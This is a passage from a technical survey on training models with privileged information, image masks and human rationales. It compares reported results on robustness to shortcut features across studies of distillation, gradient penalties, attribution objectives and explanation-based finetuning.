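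*Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) extended the idea beyond support vector machines. A first model learns to predict the labels from the privileged information alone. A second model, the student, then sees only the ordinary inputs and learns to match both the labels and the first model's probabilities. The student can learn from a probability of 0.6 that an example is close to the boundary, which it can't learn from a plain label. The paper's argument for faster learning also assumes that the first model learns at the fast rate and that the student learns faster from that model than from labels.

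They tried several kinds of privileged information on artificial data with 50 features and 200 training examples:

| Privileged information | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the boundary, when the labels are noisy | 88% | 95% |
| The inputs before noise was added | 68% | 70% |
| The three relevant features, the same for every example | 89% | 97% |
| Three relevant features that differ from example to example | 55% | 56% |

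The third case is close to naming the features that matter. The first model has only three weights to learn, and the student can then work out its 50 weights from 200 precise probabilities. Lopez-Paz and colleagues compare the last case to boxes drawn around objects in photographs. The student was linear and could not represent a rule whose relevant features change from example to example, so the result does not show that boxes are useless.

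### Are the gains real?

*Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert, 2014) found that object attributes, bounding boxes and image tags could improve accuracy in image classification. *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2024) re-examined later methods and found explanations other than the privileged information for several reported gains.

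They first reran the experiment that used noisy labels and exact distances, this time with more data. The student with privileged information stayed at 95% accuracy, while ordinary training rose from 87% with 200 examples to 94% with 1,000 and 95% with 2,000. This agrees with the theory, and Lopez-Paz and colleagues had already said that the benefit is greatest when data are scarce.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues had trained a student on shrunken images of digits, with the full-size images as privileged information, and stopped after 50 passes through the data. In a more damaging result, Provodin and colleagues found that the student's advantage disappeared when they trained all the models for longer.

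Provodin and colleagues also studied TRAM, a method by Collier and colleagues (2022) that trains a network's early layers with privileged information and then trains a new final part without it. On artificial data, TRAM learned faster than an ordinary network, but it did just as well with zeros in place of the privileged information, so the benefit came from the network's design.

Finally, they compared the methods on four real datasets. The first two rows below show AUC, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. The other rows show accuracy in per cent.

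| Task | Ordinary training | Distillation | TRAM | Privileged information also available in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting purchases | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
| Heart disease | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 67.4 |
| Hazardous asteroids | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Smoking or drinking | 69.1 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 73.1 |

The last column shows that the privileged information was useful to a model that had it, but neither method passed that benefit on to a student without it. These datasets were fairly large, so a gain confined to small samples would not have appeared. The privileged information was also further facts about each case, such as whether a shopper had clicked on a product, rather than anyone's reasons for a label. The results are good evidence against assuming that any extra information will help, but weaker evidence against telling a student which features to use.

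### Lower error is not the same as robustness

All these bounds limit the error only on new inputs from the training distribution, so a student can satisfy them and still fail after a shortcut shift.

Distillation gives a simple example. Suppose x₁ is the relevant feature and the shortcut x₂ always equals it in training. A teacher model uses only x₁, and a linear student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities. Because the two features are always equal, student weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) on (x₁, x₂) reproduce those probabilities equally well, so the probabilities give the student no information about which feature is relevant.

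A constraint on gradients can express that knowledge, but how far its effect extends beyond the training inputs depends on the model. Suppose again that the training inputs lie in Ma and Ying's two corners (both features at least 0.5, or both at most −0.5), and that the teacher uses only x₁. A linear model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, so its derivative with respect to x₂ is w₂ everywhere. Requiring that derivative to be zero at a single training input therefore removes x₂ from the model for all inputs, including those in the empty corners.

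Now take a network with two hidden units that computes

$$f(x) = -1 + 2\max(0,\, x_2 + 0.5) - 2\max(0,\, x_2 - 0.5).$$

It ignores x₁. Its output is −1 when x₂ is below −0.5, rises steadily to 1 at x₂ = 0.5, and stays there. As before, a positive output means A and a negative one means B.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Teacher | Linear model using only x₁ | Network | Network's slope in x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
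| (0.7, 0.8) | A | A | A | 0 |
| (−0.7, −0.8) | B | B | B | 0 |
| (−0.6, 0.9) | B | B | A | 0 |
| (0.6, −0.9) | A | A | B | 0 |

The network makes no errors on the training distribution and satisfies the constraint at essentially every input that distribution can produce, so more explained examples would not help. But it is wrong throughout the other two corners. Its output changes only where x₂ is between −0.5 and 0.5, so the gradient is zero in those corners too, and checking it there would not reveal the errors.

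Pukdee and colleagues also prove a bound for networks with one hidden layer, but they assume that inputs occur in every region where the gradient could differ and that the constraint holds almost everywhere. Data from two corners do not meet the first assumption.

Other attribution methods share this problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for models as flexible as typical neural networks, a family of methods that includes the popular SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be no better than guessing at whether the output is sensitive to a feature. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the path from a baseline input to the actual one. For the function 4x₂(1 − x₂), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the score is zero because the output is 0 at both ends, even though it reaches 1 halfway between them. Linear models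 are again an exception. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature many times and observing the output.

Heo and colleagues prove a bound for training on such changes. The bound depends on how far an input can be, along the irrelevant feature, from one that the model already handles correctly. In the example with two corners, an input with x₁ = −0.6 and x₂ = 1 is 1.5 away from the nearest training input with the same x₁. Changes to x₂ of up to 0.5 during training would reduce this distance to 1, and changes of up to 1.5 would reduce it to 0. The network above would then fail in training, because it would have to output B for inputs that it classifies as A.

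Even a linear model can have adversarial examples if the constraint has some slack. Suppose there are 100 features between −1 and 1, the teacher uses only the first, and the student's weights are 0.1 radian away from the teacher's, the same tolerance for which one nineteenth of the labels was enough on the sphere. The student's weight on the first feature is then 0.995, and the other 99 can each have a weight of 0.01. If the first feature is 0.5 and all the others are −1, the student's sum is 0.50 − 0.99 = −0.49, which has the wrong sign.

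## Does marking the relevant region make image models robust?

Researchers check whether marks make an image model robust by training it on images with a shortcut and testing it on images where the shortcut has changed. Viviano and colleagues compared six training methods this way. One used labels alone, and the other five also used a mark around the relevant region: training only on images with scrambled backgrounds, ActDiff, an adversarial version of ActDiff, GradMask, and the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.

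### Crosses, boxes and chest X-rays

The first task was artificial. Each image contained one or two small crosses, which could be anywhere, and the network had to count them. In the 500 training images, a small box sat in the bottom right corner if there were two crosses and in the bottom left corner if there was one. In the test images, the box was always in the opposite corner, so a network that relies on the box ranks the test images in reverse. The network trained on labels alone did this, with an AUC of 0 (guessing would give 0.5).

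With the crosses outlined, the networks trained on scrambled images or with either version of ActDiff learned to count crosses. The two gradient penalties stopped the network from relying on the box, but training was unstable and the network never reached the best scores. Across all runs, networks that generalised better tended to have heat maps that highlighted the crosses. The network trained on scrambled images was an exception, because its heat map still highlighted the box.

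Viviano and colleagues then built two tasks from real chest X-rays. The first was to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the positive images came from the PadChest collection and 10% from the NIH, and in testing these proportions were reversed. The mark was a circle that left out the edges of the image, where the two sources differed visibly. The second task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from the front or from the back. Here the marks were boxes around the signs of disease. They also trained and tested every method on versions of the tasks without a shortcut. The table gives the AUC, averaged over ten runs.

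| Training | Enlarged heart, shortcut reversed | Enlarged heart, no shortcut | Pneumonia, shortcut reversed | Pneumonia, no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Scrambled images only | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial version of ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 |

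For pneumonia, the shortcut lowered the ordinary network's AUC by 0.56, and ActDiff recovered 0.48 of that. For the enlarged heart, the shortcut lowered AUC by 0.23. The best method recovered only 0.07 of that, and its scores varied a lot between runs. A circle around the chest was probably too weak a hint, since Zech and colleagues' results suggest that the area inside it would still have contained clues to the image's source.

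Using the marks also hurt performance when there was no shortcut to remove. ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 on one task and from 0.76 to 0.60 on the other, and the network trained on scrambled pneumonia images did no better than chance on full images. GradMask did little harm, but it only raised performance to chance on the shifted pneumonia images.

Viviano and colleagues chose each method's settings using validation images in which the shortcut was reversed, as it was in the test images. Someone who does not know how the data will change has no such images, so the gains in practice could be smaller.

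The researchers had started from the common assumption that a network with a sensible heat map will generalise. They tested it by measuring the overlap between the most highlighted pixels and the marked region (the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together). ActDiff raised the AUC on shifted pneumonia images from 0.20 to 0.68, but the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask improved the overlap for enlarged hearts from 0.48 to 0.55, even without a shortcut, but the AUC barely changed. The clear link between overlap and AUC for the crosses was missing in both X-ray tasks. The datasets were small and the shifts extreme, so these results do not rule out a link elsewhere, but they are a good reason not to accept a heat map as proof that a network will generalise.

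### Four ways to use the same outline

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, separated the ways in which an outline can enter training. Let E be 1 for features inside the outline and 0 outside. Let x_in be the image with everything outside the outline blanked, and x_out the image with everything inside it blanked. Let a be the model's attribution map, made non-negative and scaled to add up to 1. In the version that later work used on pixels, the four objectives are

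$$L_{\text{suff}} = \text{CE}\big(f(x_{\text{in}}),\, y\big), \qquad L_{\text{unc}} = \text{KL}\big(f(x_{\text{out}}),\, \text{uniform}\big),$$

$$L_{\text{inv}} = \sum_i a_i\,(1 - E_i), \qquad L_{\text{align}} = 1 - \cos(a, E).$$

- **Sufficiency** trains the model to give the right label from the relevant region alone. CE is cross-entropy.
- **Uncertainty** trains it to give every label the same probability when the relevant region is missing. KL measures how far two sets of probabilities differ.
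- **Invariance** penalises attribution outside the outline.
- **Alignment** penalises any difference in shape between the attribution map and the outline.

Sufficiency and Uncertainty change the model's training inputs, while Invariance and Alignment change only its attributions. Invariance penalises attribution outside the object, whereas Alignment also penalises uneven attribution within it, even if one part of the object decides the label. For example, if an image has four pixels and the object covers the first two, an attribution map of (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) has an Invariance penalty of 0 and an Alignment penalty of 0.22.

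Ying and colleagues tested these objectives on visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about a picture. They included random marks as a control because earlier work had found that such marks could improve these models as much as marks made by people, so the gains might have had nothing to do with the teacher's knowledge. They also split question types unevenly between training and test data, so a model could not rely on which answers usually follow "How many" or "What colour". The table shows accuracy on the shifted test questions for computer-generated scenes, where the exact outline of every relevant object is known.

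| Training | Accuracy on shifted questions |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8% |
| Uncertainty | 38.3% |
| Invariance | 38.9% |
| Random regions blanked | 39.1% |
| Sufficiency | 40.9% |
| Alignment | 41.6% |
| All four objectives | 43.8% |
| All four objectives, with random marks | 33.3% |

Random marks made the combined method worse than labels alone, so its 7-point gain depended on correct marks. With Sufficiency, however, more than half of the gain appeared when the blanked regions were random. On two datasets of real photographs, the combined method gained 2.5 and 3.1 points.

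Plausibility was a poor guide to a model's accuracy here too. The model trained on all four objectives was the most accurate, but its attributions agreed less with the human marks than those of the model trained on labels alone (a rank correlation of 0.23 against 0.29). Ying and colleagues then sorted four million individual predictions by the fidelity of their attributions. When the attributions were faithful, accuracy rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible to about 90% for the most plausible. For unfaithful attributions, plausibility had essentially no relationship with accuracy. This is a correlation, but it makes sense, because an attribution can reveal a wrong reason only if it reflects what the model used.

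### Three kinds of shortcut

The shift in these tests was in the questions, so they give little information about shortcuts in the image itself. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel's *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* applied the four objectives to image classification with shortcuts of known type and strength. They pasted small pictures of clothing, in ten categories, onto photographs, and the network had to name the item. Each training set had one of three shortcuts:

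- a coloured square in the upper left corner
- the category of the background photograph
- a colour cast over the whole image.

The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. One set of 5,000 test images had the same shortcut as the training set. In another, the shortcut matched the label 10% of the time, as it would by chance with ten categories. The marks were exact outlines of the clothing.

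Dembinsky and colleagues trained an 18-layer convolutional network from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on a large photograph collection. Without marks, a stronger shortcut raised accuracy on ordinary test images and lowered it on shifted ones, so the networks were using the shortcut.

Sufficiency raised accuracy on the shifted images by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while Invariance and Alignment raised it by at most 1.6. The largest gains came from Sufficiency with coloured squares and with backgrounds that nearly always matched the label, where the ordinary network was most vulnerable. When the shortcut was weak or absent, no objective helped much. Uncertainty rarely helped. Combining the four objectives helped with some of the coloured squares, but it often removed the gain from the best single objective. The transformer showed the same pattern with smaller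 gains, because it was more robust to begin with.

With the colour cast, Sufficiency's gains were weaker and less regular, because blanking the background leaves the tint on the clothing. Invariance and Alignment came closer to matching Sufficiency, but a model whose attribution map lies entirely on the clothing can still rely on the tint. An outline cannot specify that the label depends on shape rather than colour.

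To check what the networks relied on, Dembinsky and colleagues showed them the clothing alone and the shortcut alone. With coloured squares as the shortcut, the ordinary convolutional network did better on the shortcut than on the clothing at all three strengths. Training with the Sufficiency objective moved it towards the clothing more reliably than any other single objective. Familiarity may explain part of this, because Sufficiency trains on clothing against the same plain background as the test. This concern does not apply to the gains on shifted images, which have full backgrounds.

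Greater robustness often came with lower accuracy on images where the shortcut still worked, as one would expect from a network that relies on it less. That loss still matters to someone whose images never change. ActDiff also lost accuracy on X-rays without a shortcut, which is worse because it gained no robustness there.

### Choosing settings on the test data

For each objective, Dembinsky and colleagues tried five values of the strength λ and reported the one with the highest accuracy on the shifted test images (an appendix describes tuning on validation images instead). This favours every method over the baseline, which had only one setting. If an objective had no effect and each setting's result varied randomly with a standard deviation of about one point, the best of five settings would still appear to gain 1.2 points on average.

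That would explain much of a 1.6-point gain, but not a 4.8-point gain. The ranking of the objectives is also more reliable than the size of the gains, because all the objectives had the same advantage.

### Better heat maps without better behaviour

Invariance and Alignment improved the heat maps much more, raising the share of attribution that fell on the clothing by up to 14 points on average. But Invariance trains the network to increase almost exactly this share. If 70% of the attribution is on the clothing, the Invariance penalty is 0.3. So for the type of attribution used in training, the gain mainly shows that the training worked as designed on new images.

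Other types of attribution provide a better check. Dembinsky and colleagues trained with the plain input gradient, then computed heat maps in six ways. The plain-gradient maps improved, as did those from two related methods, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP change parts of the image and measure the effect on the output, and their maps improved by a smaller amount and less consistently. We would expect this if training had changed the gradients more than the network's behaviour.

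They also tested each heat map's fidelity by removing pixels from the image in order of attribution, once starting with the highest scores and once with the lowest. If the map is faithful, the prediction should change early when the highest-scoring pixels are removed first, and late when the lowest-scoring ones are. The fidelity score is the difference between the two runs, with more weight on the early steps.

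Fidelity did not reliably improve when robustness or plausibility did. With backgrounds that matched the label 95% of the time, Sufficiency made the convolutional network more robust and more reliant on the clothing, but fidelity fell for all six types of heat map. With equally predictive coloured squares, combining all four objectives improved robustness, reliance on the clothing and plausibility, but fidelity again fell. Dembinsky and colleagues think training shifted the heat maps towards the clothing more than it shifted the network's behaviour, so the maps no longer showed that the network still relied on the square.

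A heat map's high fidelity is also not evidence that the network reasons well. If the network classifies images by the coloured square, a heat map that highlights the square is perfectly faithful.

### How attributions can change while outputs stay the same

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why this gap is possible. They prove that for any classifier and almost any gradient map, there is another classifier that has that map and gives the same outputs as the first on all realistic data. Real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, and a classifier's outputs on them determine its gradient only along those directions. The rest of the gradient can change without affecting those outputs.

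Their example is a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income:

$$s = 0.9\,\text{gender} + 0.1\,\text{income}.$$

Gender accounts for 90% of the total gradient. The bank now adds a third feature, the tax an applicant has paid, which is always 40% of income. Since 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every applicant, the bank can add any multiple of it without changing a decision:

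$$s' = s + 1000\,(0.4\,\text{income} - \text{tax}) = 0.9\,\text{gender} + 400.1\,\text{income} - 1000\,\text{tax}.$$

Gender's share of the gradient falls to 0.06%, though the bank discriminates exactly as before. If a teacher had marked gender as irrelevant, the Invariance penalty would have dropped from 0.9 to 0.0006.

Anders and colleagues show that if the data vary in d of D possible directions, the average squared difference between the actual and the chosen map can be as small as d/D, with all values scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. If photographs varied in 20 of 3,072 directions, roughly what Salvatore and colleagues estimated for one category, the difference could be as small as 0.007.

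The penalty of Ross and colleagues would still detect the bank's reliance on gender, because it measures the absolute size of the gradient for gender, which is still 0.9. But it has a similar weakness when the shortcut covers several features. For example, the shortcut might be a grey square of 16 pixels that always have the same brightness. A linear model that gives one of these pixels a weight of 1 has a penalty of 1. A model that gives each of them a weight of 1/16 depends on the square just as much, but its penalty is only 16 × (1/16)² = 1/16.

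Although nobody in these experiments was trying to deceive, ordinary training lowers the penalty in whatever way is easiest, which may not be removing the shortcut. Sufficiency is harder to satisfy while keeping the shortcut, because it tests the network's answer. If the square is missing from the image, the network cannot get the label from it, however its gradients are arranged.

### Penalising the gradient over a wider region

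Another route is a gradient that is small at each training image but large close by. Heo et al. and Ghitu et al. designed methods to prevent this and tested them on real images. One task was to classify skin lesions as cancerous or harmless. About half of the harmless images in the dataset contain a coloured patch, so a network can learn that a patch means "harmless" and do badly on harmless lesions without one. Heo et al. compared ordinary training, the gradient penalty, training on altered patches ("perturbations"), and the last two together. The final column averages the two groups without a patch.

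| Training | Harmless, no patch | Harmless, patch | Cancerous | Average without a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| Perturbations | 65.4% | 99.0% | 71.7% | 68.6% |
| Both | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

All three methods improved the accuracy of the worst group, the usual summary of such results, but the models also missed more cancers. With the gradient penalty, accuracy fell more on cancerous lesions than it rose on harmless ones without a patch. Combining the methods improved the average by about 2 points, much less than the 14 points gained on harmless lesions without a patch.

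Results were better for photographs of diseased and healthy leaves, where the shortcut was in the background. Heo and colleagues replaced the background of the test images with a uniform colour. Accuracy on the worse of the two classes was 54.8% with labels alone, 68.2% with the gradient penalty and 78.5% with perturbations.

Ghitu and colleagues penalised the largest gradient near each image (the "neighbourhood penalty" in the table below). They tested this method on six datasets, one of them text, and report about 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the skin lesions, the leaves, and a set of skin images to which they added a coloured square that predicted the diagnosis.

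| Training | Skin lesions | Leaves | Skin images with added square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 51.7% | 52.5% | 48.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 63.0% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| Perturbations and gradient penalty | 70.9% | 76.0% | 70.1% |
| Neighbourhood penalty, random samples | 78.2% | 66.5% | 69.5% |
| Neighbourhood penalty, adversarial search | 66.7% | 79.2% | 70.5% |
| Neighbourhood penalty, upper bound | 71.5% | 82.3% | 78.1% |

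These are gains in behaviour, so a penalty on attributions can work if it covers more than single points, but no version was best everywhere. The upper bound did well on all three datasets, but Ghitu and colleagues report no results for it on the two largest networks, and its accuracy fell quickly when they changed the number of layers. Random sampling was best for the skin lesions. On the leaves, its average accuracy was below that of ordinary training, and its worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 29 points between runs.

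Ghitu and colleagues also found that much of the older methods' success came from weight decay, the general smoothing that Ross and colleagues included as their "regular" term. On digits with a grey square in the corner, the accuracy of those methods depended strongly on the amount of weight decay and hardly at all on how many images had marks. Some of the robustness credited to the teacher's information may therefore have come from smoothing. The upper bound, by contrast, needed no weight decay on this task and failed only when no images had marks.

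Accurate marks mattered more than numerous ones, and marking 20% of the images was enough in some tests. Ghitu and colleagues distorted the marks on irrelevant regions in several ways. Making the marks too small did little harm. Making them too large did the most, because they then covered some of the evidence. When it is unclear where an irrelevant region ends, marking too little is therefore safer than marking too much.

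Their comparison did not include training on the relevant region alone, which had worked best for Dembinsky and colleagues, and none of their image datasets had a shortcut like the colour cast. Whether the neighbourhood penalty is better than blanking the background remains untested.

### Matching internal features

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, avoid attributions altogether. Like ActDiff, their method compares what the network computes for the full image with what it computes for the marked part alone. They add a layer between the part of the network that extracts features and the part that classifies. Training alternates between two steps:

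1. Update the whole network to predict the labels.
2. Update only the new layer, so that the features it outputs for the full image resemble those of the marked region.

The steps are separate because the gradients of two losses can pull the same weights in opposite directions. Using 60 bird photographs for training, Tao and Shokri got 77% accuracy when they trained on both losses at once and 86% when they alternated steps.

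The marks are also more specific than the outline of an object. One task was to distinguish two blue birds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, which differ mainly in beak size, so the mark was a small square around the beak. The other tasks used simple drawings, either of triangles pointing up or down or of "foxes" with triangular heads and "cats" with round ones. Tao and Shokri added coloured or plain squares to the training images as shortcuts and tested the models on images without them.

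| Task and number of training images | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxes and cats, 50 | 62.0% | 57.3% | 72.9% |
| Foxes and cats, 1,000 | 60.1% | 60.5% | 72.8% |
| Triangles, 100 | 60.6% | 57.5% | 78.4% |
| Birds, 60 | 69.8% | 73.3% | 87.8% |

To check that the networks had learned the intended rule, Tao and Shokri tested them on new shapes that follow it. For example, they cut a vertical slice from the middle of each triangle, leaving a pentagon that points the same way. Networks trained on 50 triangles without a shortcut were right on 83% of the pentagons with feature matching, 71% with labels alone and 60% with the gradient penalty. This test gives better evidence than a heat map because it depends only on the networks' answers.

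The gradient penalty may have been at a disadvantage in the drawing tasks, because Tao and Shokri fixed its strength at one value but tried nine combinations of learning rates for their own method. All the tasks had only two classes and used small networks.

For foxes and cats, feature matching did not fully protect the network from the shortcut. Without a shortcut, going from 50 to 1,000 training images raised accuracy from 59% to 84% with labels alone, and from 75% to 90% with feature matching. With the shortcut, the extra images helped neither method. At 1,000 images, the shortcut lowered accuracy by about 24 points with labels alone and about 17 points with feature matching.

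## Do human rationales make text models robust?

An outline on a photograph shows only where the evidence is. With text, the teacher can also write down why it matters. Hase and Bansal describe three ways to use such explanations: as inputs, which the model reads along with the text it has to classify; as targets, which the model learns to write along with the label; and as a prior, which makes training favour some models over others, as the contrast examples of Zaidan and colleagues do.

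Hase and Bansal used explanations as inputs because the studies they reviewed had found no gain in accuracy from training models to write explanations. Asking a person to explain every new input would be expensive, and a person's explanation often gives away the label, so they trained a second network to retrieve explanations of similar training examples and add them to the new input.

### When the explanation contains missing information

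They tested retrieval on an artificial task. Each input is a list of 20 whole numbers. The first number, the index, determines four numbers that might matter, and the second, the indicator, determines which two of them do. For example, the index 962 has the explanation (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). If the indicator is 1, the label is 1 when the list contains more 80s than 40s. If the indicator is 2, the label depends on the 17s and 27s instead.

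The training set had 5,000 lists and 500 index values, so there were only ten lists for working out each set of four numbers. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, reached about 62% accuracy from labels alone and over 98% with retrieved explanations. With 50,000 labelled lists and no explanations, it reached 87%.

Explanations made little difference when there were only a few index values and hundreds or thousands of lists for each. In that case, the model learned the rules from the labels and did as well as a model that was given them.

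### Can an explanation steer a model away from a shortcut?

The same task can include a shortcut, because comparing the two numbers that the indicator does not select can also predict the label. In one version of the training data, this comparison always gave the same answer as comparing the selected numbers, but in the test data the two agreed only half the time. Hase and Bansal always gave the model the right explanation, but it still scored only about 75%. A model would get this score by being right whenever the comparisons agree and guessing when they do not.

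Accuracy exceeded 99% only when the explanation listed all four numbers and the two comparisons agreed no more often than chance in the training data. Giving the model only the two numbers that mattered did not help, even when the comparisons were uncorrelated. Hase and Bansal think the model could not identify these numbers as an instruction because they looked like two more entries in the list.

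This is a problem for an active teacher, because if the shortcut always agrees with the label, the model cannot learn from the training data how to read the explanation. If the shortcut and label disagree often enough for the model to learn this, the labels already give it evidence against the shortcut. The model could instead learn to read explanations beforehand, from large amounts of ordinary text. Hase and Bansal expected this of large language models, which can already follow a description of a new task.

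### Three datasets without a gain

They also tried retrieval on three real datasets. The largest, e-SNLI, has about 550,000 pairs of sentences, each with a person's written reason for its label. It is a dataset for natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In the other two, TACRED and SemEval, the model decides how two things in a sentence are related, for instance whether two people are married.

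Retrieval produced no significant gain in any of nine combinations of dataset and training-set size, with differences ranging from −0.35 to +0.63 percentage points. Increasing the TACRED training data from 5,000 to 10,000 examples, without any explanations, added 1.28 points.

From the artificial task, Hase and Bansal inferred six conditions for retrieval to help:

1. The model can work out relevant information better from the input and explanation together than from the input alone.
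2. An easily computed feature, such as the index, links new inputs to the explanations that apply to them.
3. Explanations of some examples are useful for others.
4. The model knows how to interpret the explanations or can learn to.
5. The classifier is reasonably good before the retrieval network starts training.
6. The retrieval network is reasonably good before the classifier starts training.

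The second condition matters a great deal, since removing the index from the artificial inputs cut accuracy from 98.6% to 54.7%. Hase and Bansal could not tell which conditions the real datasets failed to meet, but e-SNLI may well fail the third. One of its explanations, "Not all babies are blonde", applies to one pair of sentences and probably very few others. Hase and Bansal had only 169 explanations for TACRED and 203 for SemEval.

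### Writing a reason after the answer

These comparisons used test data from the same source as the training data, so they could have missed a gain in robustness. Ross, Peters and Marasović tested for such a gain directly in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022). They trained six language models, with 140 to 774 million parameters, to give a label and then write a rationale for it. The tasks were natural language inference and commonsense multiple-choice questions.

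Sentence pairs in e-SNLI contain many shortcuts. For example, the word "nobody" often goes with contradiction, and heavy word overlap often goes with implication. One test used pairs that people had edited to change the label. Another used a "hard" subset of the ordinary test data, in which the shortcuts point to the wrong label. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when models trained on 1,000 examples also learned to write rationales. In the "shuffled" columns, the rationales belonged to other examples.

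| Model | Edited pairs, own rationales | Edited pairs, shuffled | Hard subset, own rationales | Hard subset, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | +1.0 | −5.6 | +1.4 | −4.4 |
| GPT2-medium | +0.8 | −2.5 | +3.6 | 0.0 |
| BART-large | +1.8 | −2.1 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| T5-large | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −2.6 |

The gains are small, and the hard subset has only 333 pairs, so some of the gains could be noise. But shuffled rationales did worse than real ones throughout, so the benefit did not come merely from giving the model more text to write.

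With more training data (up to 100,000 examples), having models write rationales made all of them except BART-large less robust on at least some of the tests. Larger models generally benefited more than smaller ones of the same family. On the common-sense questions, most gains were within measurement uncertainty, and with all 7,598 training examples the rationales tended to hurt the smaller models. Ross, Peters and Marasović suggest that this task may have had fewer shortcuts to correct, since they found 43 words that predicted the answer, compared with 3,496 shortcuts in the sentence pairs.

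The kind of rationale also mattered. BART-large scored 49.0% on the hard common-sense questions after training on 1,000 labels. Rationales for the right answer raised its score by 2.2 points, but rationales against the wrong answers lowered it by 3.7, and a mixture of both lowered it by 1.7. The rationales against wrong answers were longer, but shortening them did not produce a gain. By contrast, all three kinds seemed to help GPT2-medium slightly.

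### Writing the reason first

A rationale that comes after the label can affect only what the model learns in training, not the answer it has just given. In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) reversed the order, so the model wrote an explanation before its answer.

They planted a shortcut in each training set of 1,000 examples by choosing which examples to include. In one set, every offensive post was long and every inoffensive one was short. Other shortcuts were a present-tense verb, a plural noun, and membership of a group of similar texts formed by software. People would find the last of these hard to spot. The shortcut matched the label perfectly in training but not in the test data. The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters), averaged over these shortcuts.

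| Task | No shortcut, labels only | No shortcut, explanations | Shortcut, labels only | Shortcut, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which sentence makes more sense? | 97.0% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 91.7% |
| Is the claim true? | 84.2% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 79.1% |
| Does the premise imply the hypothesis? | 91.6% | 89.2% | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| Is the post offensive? | 79.0% | 75.0% | 67.9% | 70.4% |

The average correlation between the model's answers and the shortcut fell from 0.384 to 0.167. Explanations usually helped most where the ordinary model had relied heavily on the shortcut. But when length predicted whether a post was offensive, accuracy rose only from 50.4% to 53.4%, barely better than guessing between two answers.

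Model size also made a large difference. Averaged over tasks and shortcuts, explanations added 1.8 points for the smallest GPT-3 model (2.7 billion parameters) and 6.9 for the largest. Without a shortcut, they subtracted 13.2 points for the smallest and 1.8 for the largest. The smallest models that Ludan and colleagues tested, versions of BART and T5, relied less on the shortcut after training with explanations but were no more accurate. This agrees fairly well with the small and mixed effects that Ross, Peters and Marasović found in models of similar size.

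### Directing attention to the words that matter

A model does not have to write a rationale to learn from it. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, used the e-SNLI explanations to train a model's attention, the weights that determine how much each word contributes to what the network computes next. A network has several sets of these weights, called heads. The training loss was

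$$L = L_{\text{NLI}} + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i}(a_{hi} - d_i)^2.$$

L_NLI is the ordinary loss for the labels, and a_hi is the attention head h gives to word i. H is the number of heads trained in this way, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The target d_i is split equally among the words the explanation uses and is 0 for all others.

In one example, a dog swims in the premise and sleeps in the hypothesis, and the explanation is that a dog cannot do both. The target is 1/4 for each of four words, which are "swims", "sleeping" and "dog" in each sentence. A head that divides its attention equally among these four has a penalty of 0, while one that puts all its attention on a full stop has a penalty of 1 + 4 × (1/4)² = 1.25.

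Stacey and colleagues trained BERT, another pretrained language model, on the whole of e-SNLI and averaged the results over 25 runs:

| Test data | Labels only | With supervised attention |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| Pairs that a model misjudged from the hypothesis alone | 79.4% | 80.2% |
| MNLI, pairs from other kinds of text (average of two sets) | 72.4% | 73.3% |
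| HANS, pairs on which shortcuts in wording fail | 56.8% | 58.4% |
| ANLI, pairs that people wrote to be difficult | 31.8% | 31.4% |

When they shuffled the attention targets, accuracy fell below that of the model trained on labels alone on every dataset for which they report this control, so it mattered which words the targets marked. The gains are small, though, and 58.4% on HANS is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between its two labels.

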